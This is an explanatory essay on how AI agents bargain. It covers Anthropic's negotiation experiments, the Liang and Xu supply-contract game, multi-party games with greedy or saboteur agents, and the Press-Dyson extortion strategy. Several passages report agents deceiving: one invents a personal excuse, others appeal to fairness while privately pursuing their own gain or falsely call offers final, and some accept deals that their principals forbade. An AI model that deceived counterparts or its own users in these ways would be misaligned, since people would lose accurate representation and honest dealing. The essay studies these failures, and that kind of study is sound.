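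None of the four studies varied these factors one at a time. Finding out which ones matter would require testing the same seller, with the same asking and minimum prices, under both aggressive and neutral prompts, against weak and strong buyers, and with and without rival sellers. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that a prompt can change results considerably, but that simply asking for aggression is a poor way to do it.

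### What an agent owes the other side

Anthropic also has to decide how hard Claude should bargain when a client asks for the best possible deal. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was consulting law firms on the question. According to Colliander's summary of the report, Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The cases it had in mind included haggling over a purchase, settling customer-service disputes and negotiating a better salary. 凤凰网 reported that the company was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another, and that it declined to comment.

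One idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check in with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

The first two choices affect bargaining power as well as accountability. A signed mandate with a price limit could work like the board resolution in Schelling's example, and frequent check-ins would weaken that commitment. But check-ins would have let the employee with two snowboards stop the purchase.

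Anthropic had already set a general standard in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and why. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of those that act in bad faith.

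This standard restricts deceit and cruelty much more than it restricts hard bargaining. A Claude agent selling the camera could open at 195, concede slowly and keep its reservation value private, but it could not invent a rival buyer offering 180. The cooperative agents in Project Swap that gave up better books for others had instructions to look after everyone. An agent that did the same without such instructions would be representing the other side at its client's expense.

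Agents can say false things even when nobody is trying to gain an advantage. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply by falsely claiming that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person online, and says that such inventions show the risk of running a market like this without further safeguards. This one did no harm, but a made-up deadline or competing offer could change a price.

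Anthropic's researchers point out in the Project Swap report, as Colliander recounts, that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Agents agreed with their owners on only 61% of pairs of books, so many might fail that test.

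Limits on aggressive bargaining would do little about differences between models, which had the larger effect in Project Swap. A polite, honest agent running on a strong model can still get the better of an agent on a weaker one, and the person on the losing side may never find out. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that capable models could give bargaining skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. She added that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

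## Buyer and supplier agents from different companies: openings and patience

In Anthropic's office markets, the model an agent ran on mattered more than its instructions, but every model was a Claude. A firm with thousands of suppliers will meet agents that run on many companies' models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract among nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with what game theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers.

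### One round of the game

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), and the seller considers both equally likely. One side proposes a contract and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, they switch roles. If ten rounds pass without a deal, both get nothing.

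Suppose demand is high and the buyer wants 80 units. Demand varies a little, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them, for $4,561 in total. Making all 80 costs the seller $2,400, which leaves a surplus of $2,161. The buyer offers $3,000, which would give the seller a profit of $600 and the buyer $1,561. The seller refuses and asks for $3,700 in the second round, and the buyer accepts. The seller makes $1,300 and the buyer $861.

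However, each extra round reduces the value of a deal to each agent. The fraction that remains is the agent's discount factor. If both factors are 0.9, the second-round profits are worth $1,170 to the seller and $775 to the buyer. By refusing the $600, the seller has gained $570, but the two sides together have lost $216. If the seller's factor were 0.4, its $1,300 would be worth only $520, and it should have taken the $600.

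An impatient agent therefore has to settle for less, as in Abreu and Gul's model. If both sides knew the demand, whoever proposed first would offer the other side exactly what it could get by waiting. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, this leads to

*proposer's share* = (1 − *responder's factor*) / (1 − *proposer's factor* × *responder's factor*).

With both discount factors at 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%, of the surplus. If the responder's factor falls to 0.4, the proposer gets 0.6 / 0.64, or 94%.

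Hidden demand complicates this, because a high-demand buyer would like to pass for a low-demand one and pay less. Liang and Xu's benchmark builds on an equilibrium that Feng, Lai and Lu published in 2015, in which the size of the order reveals the buyer's demand. A low-demand buyer orders slightly fewer than 40 units, which is too few for a high-demand buyer to gain by imitating it. If the buyer proposes first, the two sides agree at once. If the seller proposes first, it offers a contract meant for a high-demand buyer, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Rational agents would need 1.25 rounds on average.

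### Nearly every deal closed, but late

Liang and Xu gave the agents all the numbers except the buyer's demand, which only the buyer saw, and left them to work out a strategy. In 2,160 negotiations, each model faced a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the discount factors. Overall they kept 66%, compared with 96% for the rational benchmark.

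The strongest models were also the slowest. The three companies' flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus before delay costs, compared with 91.0% for the three weakest models, but they took half a round longer. After delay costs, both groups kept 65% of the surplus.

Most of the extra time probably went into haggling over price. Buyers who proposed first asked for roughly the right quantities straight away (78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low), yet their negotiations took as long as the others. The prompts may have encouraged the haggling. Both agents were told that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder, which gives a responder a reason to reject a decent offer just to make the next one.

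The practical effect of this delay depends on how much time passes between rounds. Two language models can exchange offers in seconds, so taking three rounds instead of one might make almost no difference. If a manager has to approve every counteroffer, three rounds could take weeks. For this reason, Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompts, the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and captured about as much surplus.

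Some agents agreed to deals at a loss, although their prompts forbade it. With GPT-4o-mini, the model that ran every agent in the MIT competition, one side lost money in 36% of deals. In one case, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for $2,161, and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". The flagship models never made this mistake against copies of themselves. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a similar failure in another experiment, where a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

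Errors like these make a hard line more profitable than the earlier calculations suggest. A demand beyond the other side's reservation value should always fail, but a weak model sometimes accepts one, and the hard-liner then gets more than the entire surplus. A program that checks each contract for a loss before the agent can accept it would prevent this.

### When the companies' models met

Liang and Xu then paired the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in both the buyer and supplier roles. Each row of the table covers 240 negotiations, and the profits are before delay costs.

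| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT | 54% | $845 | $711 | 3.80 |
| Gemini | Qwen | 79% | $1,158 | $315 | 2.35 |
| GPT | Gemini | 43% | $691 | $843 | 2.79 |
| GPT | Qwen | 66% | $972 | $467 | 2.24 |
| Qwen | GPT | 59% | $918 | $616 | 4.13 |
| Qwen | Gemini | 61% | $957 | $587 | 4.70 |

Gemini took 67% of the surplus on average as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller. GPT took 55% as a buyer and kept 43% as a seller. Qwen took 60% as a buyer but kept only 27% as a seller.

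Gemini's first offers claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus, and in its private reasoning it worked out which side would lose less by waiting. GPT reasoned more about fair splits and covering its costs. Qwen gave little reasoning and, when selling, tended to respond with a price slightly above cost. Liang and Xu only describe these differences because they can't tell which part of each company's training produced them. Tone alone doesn't explain the differences between companies, since they largely remained when each model bargained with a copy of itself using only numbers.

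A firm that tested models only against copies of themselves could easily choose the wrong purchasing agent. Qwen's buyers took 91% of the surplus from Qwen's sellers, while Gemini's buyers took 54% from Gemini's sellers. But Qwen's sellers were the weakest of the three models' sellers, and against other companies' sellers, Qwen's buyers took a smaller share than Gemini's did.

Between two models from the same company, the stronger one got better terms. GPT-5.2 made $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Across companies, general ability was a poor predictor of which model would get better terms, since Qwen3-Max is also a flagship model.

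The ranking applies to these versions of the models, and Liang and Xu expect it to change as companies update them. They did not test any models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. A more recent Yale comparison covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but the university's announcement did not name the models or the winner (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026).

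### An aggressive opening that costs only time

All 1,440 negotiations between the companies' flagships ended in a deal. Gemini could open by claiming nearly everything without losing a single sale.

The rules of the game help explain this. An agent could accept or reject an offer but couldn't leave, so talks could fail only if the two sides rejected each other's offers for all ten rounds. Both sides earned nothing without a contract, so any profitable contract was better than none. In the MIT competition, by contrast, agents could walk away, and about three in ten negotiations failed.

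When every negotiation ends in a deal, the agreement rates drop out of the break-even rule and delay takes their place. A hard line pays if

*profit*(hard) / *profit*(soft) > 1 / *discount factor* ^ *extra rounds*.

When selling to Gemini, GPT held out 1.45 rounds longer than Qwen and made $711, compared with Qwen's $315. With a discount factor of 0.9, GPT's profit is worth about $610 when discounted to the time of Qwen's earlier deal, which is still nearly twice what Qwen made. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth only about $190, and GPT would have done better to settle when Qwen did. The break-even factor is about 0.57, which suggests that holding out is more profitable unless each extra round reduces the deal's value by more than about 43%. This is a rough calculation because the profits and rounds are averages over different levels of patience.

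The same formula applies when the counterpart might leave. If the buyer has a 10% chance of walking away after each rejection, each one cuts the deal's expected value to the seller by 10%, as a discount factor of 0.9 would. Liang and Xu mention this interpretation but don't rely on it. On that reading, holding out would have benefited GPT even if Gemini had been quite likely to leave. But a real buyer's chance of leaving would probably rise with the size of the demand, so an opening that claims 90% of the surplus is riskier than a fixed discount factor suggests.

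Holding out longest wasn't always best even here. Gemini took half a round longer than GPT when selling to Qwen and made slightly less.

The agents also made little use of the threat that Schelling described. In the negotiations between copies, a language model compared each agent's messages with its private reasoning. It found that agents falsely called an offer final in only 0.7% of turns. In 56% of turns, it found that an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning privately only about its own gain. No human checked these labels, so the percentages are approximate. But if they are roughly right, an agent shouldn't take another model's appeal to fairness as evidence that the offer is fair.

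### Telling an agent to be patient

A person's patience depends on their circumstances, but a principal can write any discount factor into an agent's prompt. Liang and Xu call this prompted patience. For example, a supplier that urgently needs cash can send an agent that bargains as if the supplier were in no hurry.

The number does affect the terms. The table shows the buyer's share when each model faced its own copy.

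| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% | 91.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% | 13.1% |

The agents stayed much closer to an even split than theory predicts. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.7 lost nothing compared with one at 0.9, although the predicted loss was half its share. Sellers took advantage of an impatient buyer only when the gap in patience was large, and even then only partly.

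Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of how agents divided the surplus, and attribute 90% of the explained variation to it. But their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and it did not include the company that made the model as a factor. The average buyer's share was 70% for Alibaba's models and 40% for OpenAI's, a gap about as large as the one between the most and least favourable patience settings in the table.

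Overstating its patience could get a seller a larger share. Suppose the seller's true discount factor is 0.7 and the buyer's is 0.9. By Rubinstein's formula, a seller who proposes first gets 27%, but it gets 53% if both agents believe its factor is 0.9. In theory they still agree immediately, so no value is lost to delay. With real agents, overstating patience may prolong the talks, and the seller's principal still loses 30% of the deal's remaining value every round. The advantage disappears if the talks last nearly two rounds longer.

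Liang and Xu tested this by telling one side's agent that its factor was 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, while the other side's stayed at 0.9. They then calculated what each deal was worth to a principal with a given true factor. The table shows how many of the nine models earned the most, on average, under each kind of instruction.

| True factor | Role | Best to understate patience | Best to tell the truth | Best to overstate patience |
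|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Seller | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 0 | 9 | not tested |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 5 | 4 | not tested |

Sellers mostly benefited from seeming patient, but buyers often earned less when they seemed more patient. Even when the principal really was patient, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their prompts gave a lower discount factor, which made them seem less patient. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 on average and GPT-5-mini $234, in a game with an average surplus of about $1,560. When the seller proposed first, buyers did best with a discount factor of 0.7, whether their demand was high or low.

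Depending on the AI model, the less patient buyers reached more deals, got better terms or finished sooner. Rubinstein's bargaining model can't account for this, because in it a bargainer never gains by looking less patient. An instruction to be patient can evidently make an agent reject offers it should have accepted, and some AI models are worse than others at deciding which offers to accept.

A firm that copied the best settings would probably gain less than the reported figures suggest. For sellers with a true factor of 0.7, Liang and Xu estimate an average gain of $67 over telling the truth, or about 4% of the surplus. To get this figure, they took the best of three averages in each situation, and each average came from only 15 negotiations. Picking the highest of three noisy averages produces an apparent gain even when the instruction makes no difference. Their statistical tests do,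 however, rule out the possibility that the instruction has no effect.

The experiment also gave prompted patience unusually favourable conditions, because the other side's prompt presented the same number as fact. Schelling thought a commitment needed this kind of visibility, which few real negotiations offer. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when the other side can't see the number. The instruction could then work only by changing how the agent itself bargains.

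### Why some models yield

Qwen's sellers gave up most of the surplus even though they had the same information about costs and patience as the others. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a related weakness in an older Qwen model and in DeepSeek-R1. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some negotiations, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

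A good negotiator would use such a list to trade concessions across the ten terms. The informed agents recognised the other side's priorities and discussed them early in their private reasoning, but sellers tended to simply give buyers what they wanted. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The offers looked more like trades, but the final deals were no more efficient.

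The final terms were much more closely linked to the first price named than to how much each side valued the ten terms. This gives an agent a strong reason to open high against such models, especially because the rules again discouraged walking away. Cosentino and colleagues set each agent's reservation value at the worst contract within its permitted range, so almost any deal was better than none. But this link with the first price doesn't prove that the opening caused the result, since an agent that opens high may also concede less later.

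Models yield easily, but other researchers have found them rigid. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adjusted to the situation and to their opponent, while the models opened at the extremes of the bargaining zone and kept aiming for fixed points, however strong or weak their position was.

Both weaknesses can occur in the same model. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between companies, Qwen's buyers conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 per unit no matter which side was more patient, so they gave away too much when they were the more patient side. Gemini's buyers conceded $7.60 per unit when the seller was more patient and only $2.10 when they were. At least one newer model therefore adjusted to its bargaining position, and it was also the most successful of the three.

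An agent that concedes too readily can earn less even when its offers usually succeed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) tested 216 people, several leading language models and Bayesian agents in the same multi-player trading games. The Bayesian agents were programs built for the task that used probability to update their estimates as they played. They earned the most, although the other players frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models made more conservative offers and earned about as much as people did. By the break-even rule, the Bayesian agents' better terms more than made up for their rejected proposals.

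The language models may bargain cautiously to avoid rejection. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), models played the ultimatum game, where one rejection leaves both sides with nothing. Some models offered the other player a large share, which looked altruistic, but their reasoning cited the risk that the other player would refuse. Such caution can be sensible when there is only one offer. In Liang and Xu's game, a rejection only uses up one round and passes the turn to the other side. The prompts for Qwen's sellers explained this rule, so if the sellers conceded so much to avoid rejection, the explanation wasn't enough to prevent it.

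## Negotiations among several parties: one greedy agent and many

When two parties bargain, anything extra that a hard-liner wins comes from a single counterpart, who can refuse. If several parties have to agree, each of the others may need to give up only a little to satisfy one demanding member. But if too many members are demanding, no deal can satisfy enough of the parties.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on a six-party negotiation game adapted from a classroom exercise. A company wants to build a sports complex on the coast, and a ministry would help pay for it. An environmental group, a trade union, the neighbouring cities and the local governor also have a say. The parties negotiate over five issues: the grant, the location, environmental protection, compensation for the cities and hiring rules. Each issue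 has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

Each party has a secret score sheet that gives points for every option, adding up to 100 for its ideal deal, and a minimum score, called its reservation value. The company opens with its ideal deal, and the agents then take 24 turns supporting earlier deals or suggesting new ones. Finally, the company makes a formal proposal, which passes if at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry, reach their minimum scores. The company and the ministry therefore each have a veto. If the proposal fails, every party gets its minimum score. If all six agree, the company earns a 10-point bonus.

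### Which demands the others can absorb

A smaller, invented game shows why the veto matters. Four parties each need at least 50 points. A deal passes if the company, the ministry and at least one of the other two reach that minimum.

| Deal | Company | Ministry | Environmental group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 52 | 55 | 80 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 52 | 50 | 80 |
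| E | 55 | 80 | 52 | 50 |

All five deals pass if everyone accepts 50 points. Suppose the environmental group insists on 70. If the other three parties want its support, they can switch from deal A to deal B, which gives the group 20 more points. The others lose 5 to 8 points each but stay above their minimums. They can also ignore the group, because every deal on the list is acceptable to the three of them.

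| Who insists on 70 | Deals that still pass |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B, C, D, E |
| Environmental group | A, B, C, D, E |
| Environmental group and union | B, D |
| Company | C |
| Company and ministry | None |
| Everybody | None |

The score sheets in Abdelnabi and colleagues' game are similarly lopsided. The environmental group cares about only two issues, the location and environmental protection. If it gets everything it wants on both, the company loses at most 25 of its 100 points, and the ministry also prefers the strictest protection. Before the bonus, two of the 720 deals give the group all 100 points and still pass, although both leave the union below its minimum. The company's wishes are harder to satisfy. It most wants a large grant, which the ministry doesn't want to pay, and no deal that passes gives the company more than 77 points before the bonus.

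### What the greedy agents did

Abdelnabi and colleagues told some agents to be "greedy", that is, to maximise their own score while still aiming for an agreement. The other agents didn't know about this instruction. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, using two models from 2024 and 20 games per setting. The table shows how often the final proposal passed, with the original results for GPT-4 in the last column.

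| Who was greedy | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 (original study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| Environmental group | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| Company | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| All six | 50% | 15% | 26% |

A greedy company lowered the success rate with all three models. A greedy environmental group lowered it with GPT-4, but the rate rose with the two newer models. When every party was greedy, the rate fell sharply with Qwen and GPT-4, much as earnings fell in the two-party population once hard agents became common. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate fell by only one game in 20.

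In the reproduction, at most one game in ten satisfied all six parties, so most of the deals that passed left one party below its minimum.

The greedy environmental group finished 12.86 points above the group average with GPT-4o mini and 24.85 points above it with Qwen. With both models, it scored higher than when instructed to compromise. In one of the original GPT-4 games, all the parties agreed to the deal that gave the greedy agent its highest possible score.

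With GPT-4, the environmental group had to weigh better terms against fewer deals. Its surplus is its score above its minimum of 50. The agreement rate fell from 81% to 57%, so by the break-even rule the group needs about 42% more surplus from each deal, assuming that every deal that passes meets its minimum. Moving from a deal worth 70 points to one worth 77 would increase its surplus by 35%, which is not quite enough. Moving to a deal worth 100 would more than double it.

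### Why one greedy agent might help

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other agents compensate for a single greedy party by conceding earlier or forming broader coalitions. They didn't test this explanation, but one GPT-4 transcript shows how it could work. The greedy environmental group pressed for the strictest protection and offered to back the others on the three issues it didn't care about. An agent that states a firm demand on one issue and is flexible on the rest makes it easier to find a deal that passes.

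The other agents can also compensate too much. In another GPT-4 game with a greedy agent, the company went along with a consensus on strict protection and proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself, although its minimum was 55. The bonus for unanimity was supposed to make up the difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that compromising this much can prevent a deal, since the company must also reach its own minimum.

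Compensation may also depend on how greedily the greedy agents behave. Qwen's environmental group finished about twice as far above the average as GPT-4o mini's, which suggests that Qwen followed the instruction to be greedy more closely. That could explain why six greedy Qwen agents rarely agreed while six greedy GPT-4o mini agents did nearly as well as six compromising ones, but two models are too few to establish the link.

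### Greed without the power to refuse

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the agents in this game never vote. The software counts a party as accepting any proposal that meets its minimum, which limits what we can learn from the game about hard bargaining. A greedy environmental group can argue for more, but it can't turn down a deal worth 51 points. Only the company can act on its greed directly, because it writes the final proposal.

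García and colleagues also had the company's agent work alone, using only the public description of the game and its own score sheet. With GPT-4o mini, it found a deal that could pass in 80% of games, the same rate as when all six agents talked. Success therefore depends mostly on whether the company can guess a workable compromise, which helps explain why a greedy company did harm more consistently than other greedy parties.

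In García and colleagues' own test with a greedy party, success fell from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o mini and from 100% to 30% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran only ten games per setting and don't make clear which party was greedy. It was probably the company, since success also fell to zero when its agent worked alone.

Small samples are a problem in the 2026 reproduction too. The rise from 55% to 80% with GPT-4o mini is a difference of only five games, which could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). GPT-4's fall from 81% to 57% is about the same size, so the apparent disagreement between the two models could be partly noise. Qwen's fall from 85% to 15% is far too large to be due to chance.

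The baseline of 55% is also uncertain. García and colleagues got 70% and 80% from the same model with two different prompts. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of reasoning steps in the prompt, and GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. If 55% understates how often compromising GPT-4o mini agents can succeed, the benefit of greed is smaller than it appears.

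For similar reasons, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues doubt that the benchmark can rank models. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the sports-complex games but in none of the games in another scenario, where Qwen succeeded in 80%. A simple program that adjusted the issues in random order passed 63% of the sports-complex games, more than GPT-4o mini. They also found that the original scoring code lowered the company's minimum by 10 points, which may have inflated GPT-4's results. Comparing rows within one model's column is therefore safer than comparing columns. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites this sensitivity to models and settings as a reason to test negotiation on two models instead of one.

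### When the agents can vote

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave agents real votes. Five parties considered up to 15 proposals in each game, and a deal needed four votes, including the proposer's. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. One or two of the others were hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum until the rest seemed to have nothing left to offer. Every game had seven to ten possible deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties.

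In the games with two hard bargainers, agents reached a deal 47% of the time when running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.5% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast. The hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that exceeded their own minimum on Gemini and 81% on Grok.

A deal could pass with one refusal, which usually came from the saboteur, so each of the other four parties effectively had a veto. Many talks failed because a single hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against a proposal that met every honest party's minimum. In the versions where agents scored their trust in each other, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainers usually knew who the saboteur was, but in only 0.8% of these cases did they recognise that their own vote was decisive.

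It is unclear how much harm the second hard bargainer did. With only one hard bargainer, Gemini agents agreed in 36.5% of games and Grok agents in 45.5%, but those games used different score sheets, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

Here too, the same instruction affected models very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini agents reached a deal in about 95% of games despite the hard bargainers and the saboteur, although some of GPT-5.4-Mini's deals gave a party less than its minimum.

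Showing agents their trust scores did not significantly raise the agreement rate. In games with one hard bargainer, telling Grok agents how to use the scores raised their agreement rate from 45.5% to as much as 68.5% and the honest parties' average surplus by up to 45%. In games with two hard bargainers, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents the same scores with and without this guidance. With the guidance, hard bargainers accepted more of the honest parties' offers, and when they settled, they more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking any deal. Gemini identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok but gained less from the guidance, because its hard bargainers mostly ignored their trust scores when casting a decisive vote.

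## Repeated dealings: extortion and its limits

Most of the agents described so far never met the same counterpart again, so the counterpart could not retaliate later against a hard-liner. But when a purchasing agent renews a contract with the same supplier every year, a hard bargain one year can lead to worse terms the next if the supplier remembers it.

### A dilemma that repeats

Researchers usually use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study repeated dealings. In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

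| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 5 |
| A defects | A scores 5, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two defectors get only 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

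Repetition can change the calculation. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, and then defects for ever. If *w* is the chance that another round follows each one, A can expect these totals:

always cooperate: 3 / (1 − *w*)

always defect: 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Cooperating pays more when *w* is above 0.5. Below that, the relationship is likely to end before B's retaliation has cost A very much.

The game resembles a business relationship in which each side can keep to a fair bargain or take a little extra. A supplier can deliver the agreed quality or cut corners, and a buyer can pay on time or invent complaints. In an integrative negotiation, an agent can reveal its real priorities, which helps both sides find trades, or it can hide them and exploit what the other side reveals.

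The prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of haggling over a price, though. Players can't make offers, such as a 60–40 split, and there is no impasse, since even two defectors score 1 each. Players also give up less by resisting than bargainers do. An agent that meets a demand for 70 gets 30 by yielding and nothing by holding out, whereas a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting back. Strategies that rely on retaliation therefore look better in the dilemma than they would in a price negotiation.

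### Tit-for-tat wins on points

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the game against one another, 200 rounds per match. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) ranked the 14 entries, along with a program that moved at random, by total points. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, while two players who always cooperate would each score 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. Vaccaro compared the warm agents at MIT to these nice strategies.

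Tit-for-tat defects only in reply, so it can't outscore any opponent in a match, yet it won the tournament. Another entry, Joss, played almost the same way but occasionally defected unprovoked. According to the scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), Joss outscored 12 of its 14 opponents and tied with the other two, but finished twelfth of 15. Its unprovoked defections against tit-for-tat set off long runs of retaliation, so it won that match 230 to 225 when both could have scored 600.

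Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the group winners to a final, and worked through all 756,756 ways of doing this. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the most successful program won 30%. Tit-for-tat would also have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points. This second objection matters less for a bargaining agent, whose principal usually cares how much it earns, not whether the other side earned more.

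For *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Axelrod ran a second tournament with 62 entrants who knew the results of the first, and tit-for-tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues ran the surviving code 25,000 times for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), and tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. The field suited it because many entrants had learned from the first tournament that nice programs did well, and the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average.

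When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance that a move would come out wrong, tit-for-tat lost its lead. After one mistaken defection, two copies of tit-for-tat take turns retaliating, which cuts their average score from 3 points a round to 2.5. Software agents that misread a late delivery or a garbled message as bad faith could get stuck in the same cycle.

Tit-for-tat also did worse against more varied opponents. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, it dropped out of the top 16. Automated training had produced 11 of those 16. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an earlier tournament of 176 strategies, which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), the best performers cooperate with strong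 opponents and exploit weak ones. Gahboninho did something similar in ANAC.

### How to extort a partner who learns

These programs profit from particular weaknesses in their opponents. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that need only a partner who tries to raise its own score. A player X who uses one of them fixes the relation between the two players' long-run average scores:

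*score*(X) − 1 = *m* × (*score*(Y) − 1).

The 1 is what each player gets if both always defect, and X chooses the multiple *m*. With a multiple of 3, X's gain above 1 is three times Y's, no matter how Y plays. Press and Dyson call this extortion.

X needs to remember only the last round. For a multiple of 3, Press and Dyson give these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that X cooperates now |
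|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

For any multiple *m*, the four probabilities in the same order are 1 − 2*k*(*m* − 1), 1 − *k*(4*m* + 1), *k*(*m* + 4) and 0. The number *k* sets how sharply X reacts and can be at most 1 / (4*m* + 1). The table uses 1/26, half the maximum for a multiple of 3. With a multiple of 1 and a *k* of 1/5, the probabilities become 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit-for-tat, the fair member of the same family.

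Suppose Y always cooperates. X then defects with probability 4/26 after a round in which it cooperated, and cooperates with probability 7/26 after a round in which it defected. Over time, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73 a round, and Y averages 7 × 3 / 11 = 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1.

| How Y plays | X scores | Y scores |
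|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

If Y cares only about its own score, it does best to cooperate every time, and each improvement it finds raises X's score by three times as much as its own. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that made small changes whenever they raised its score, against an X with a multiple of 5. In every run, Y ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 a round while X scored 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. X can't keep raising the multiple indefinitely, because Y's best score falls towards 1 and Y loses its reason to cooperate.

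If Y realises that X might change course, it can also defect, which lowers both players' scores, until X settles for a smaller multiple. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. But refusing achieves nothing if X "has fixed her strategy and then gone to lunch". A software agent with fixed instructions and an absent principal fits this description. It has the kind of commitment that Schelling described, but Y doesn't have to know about the commitment for the extortion to work, as long as Y keeps looking for a better score.

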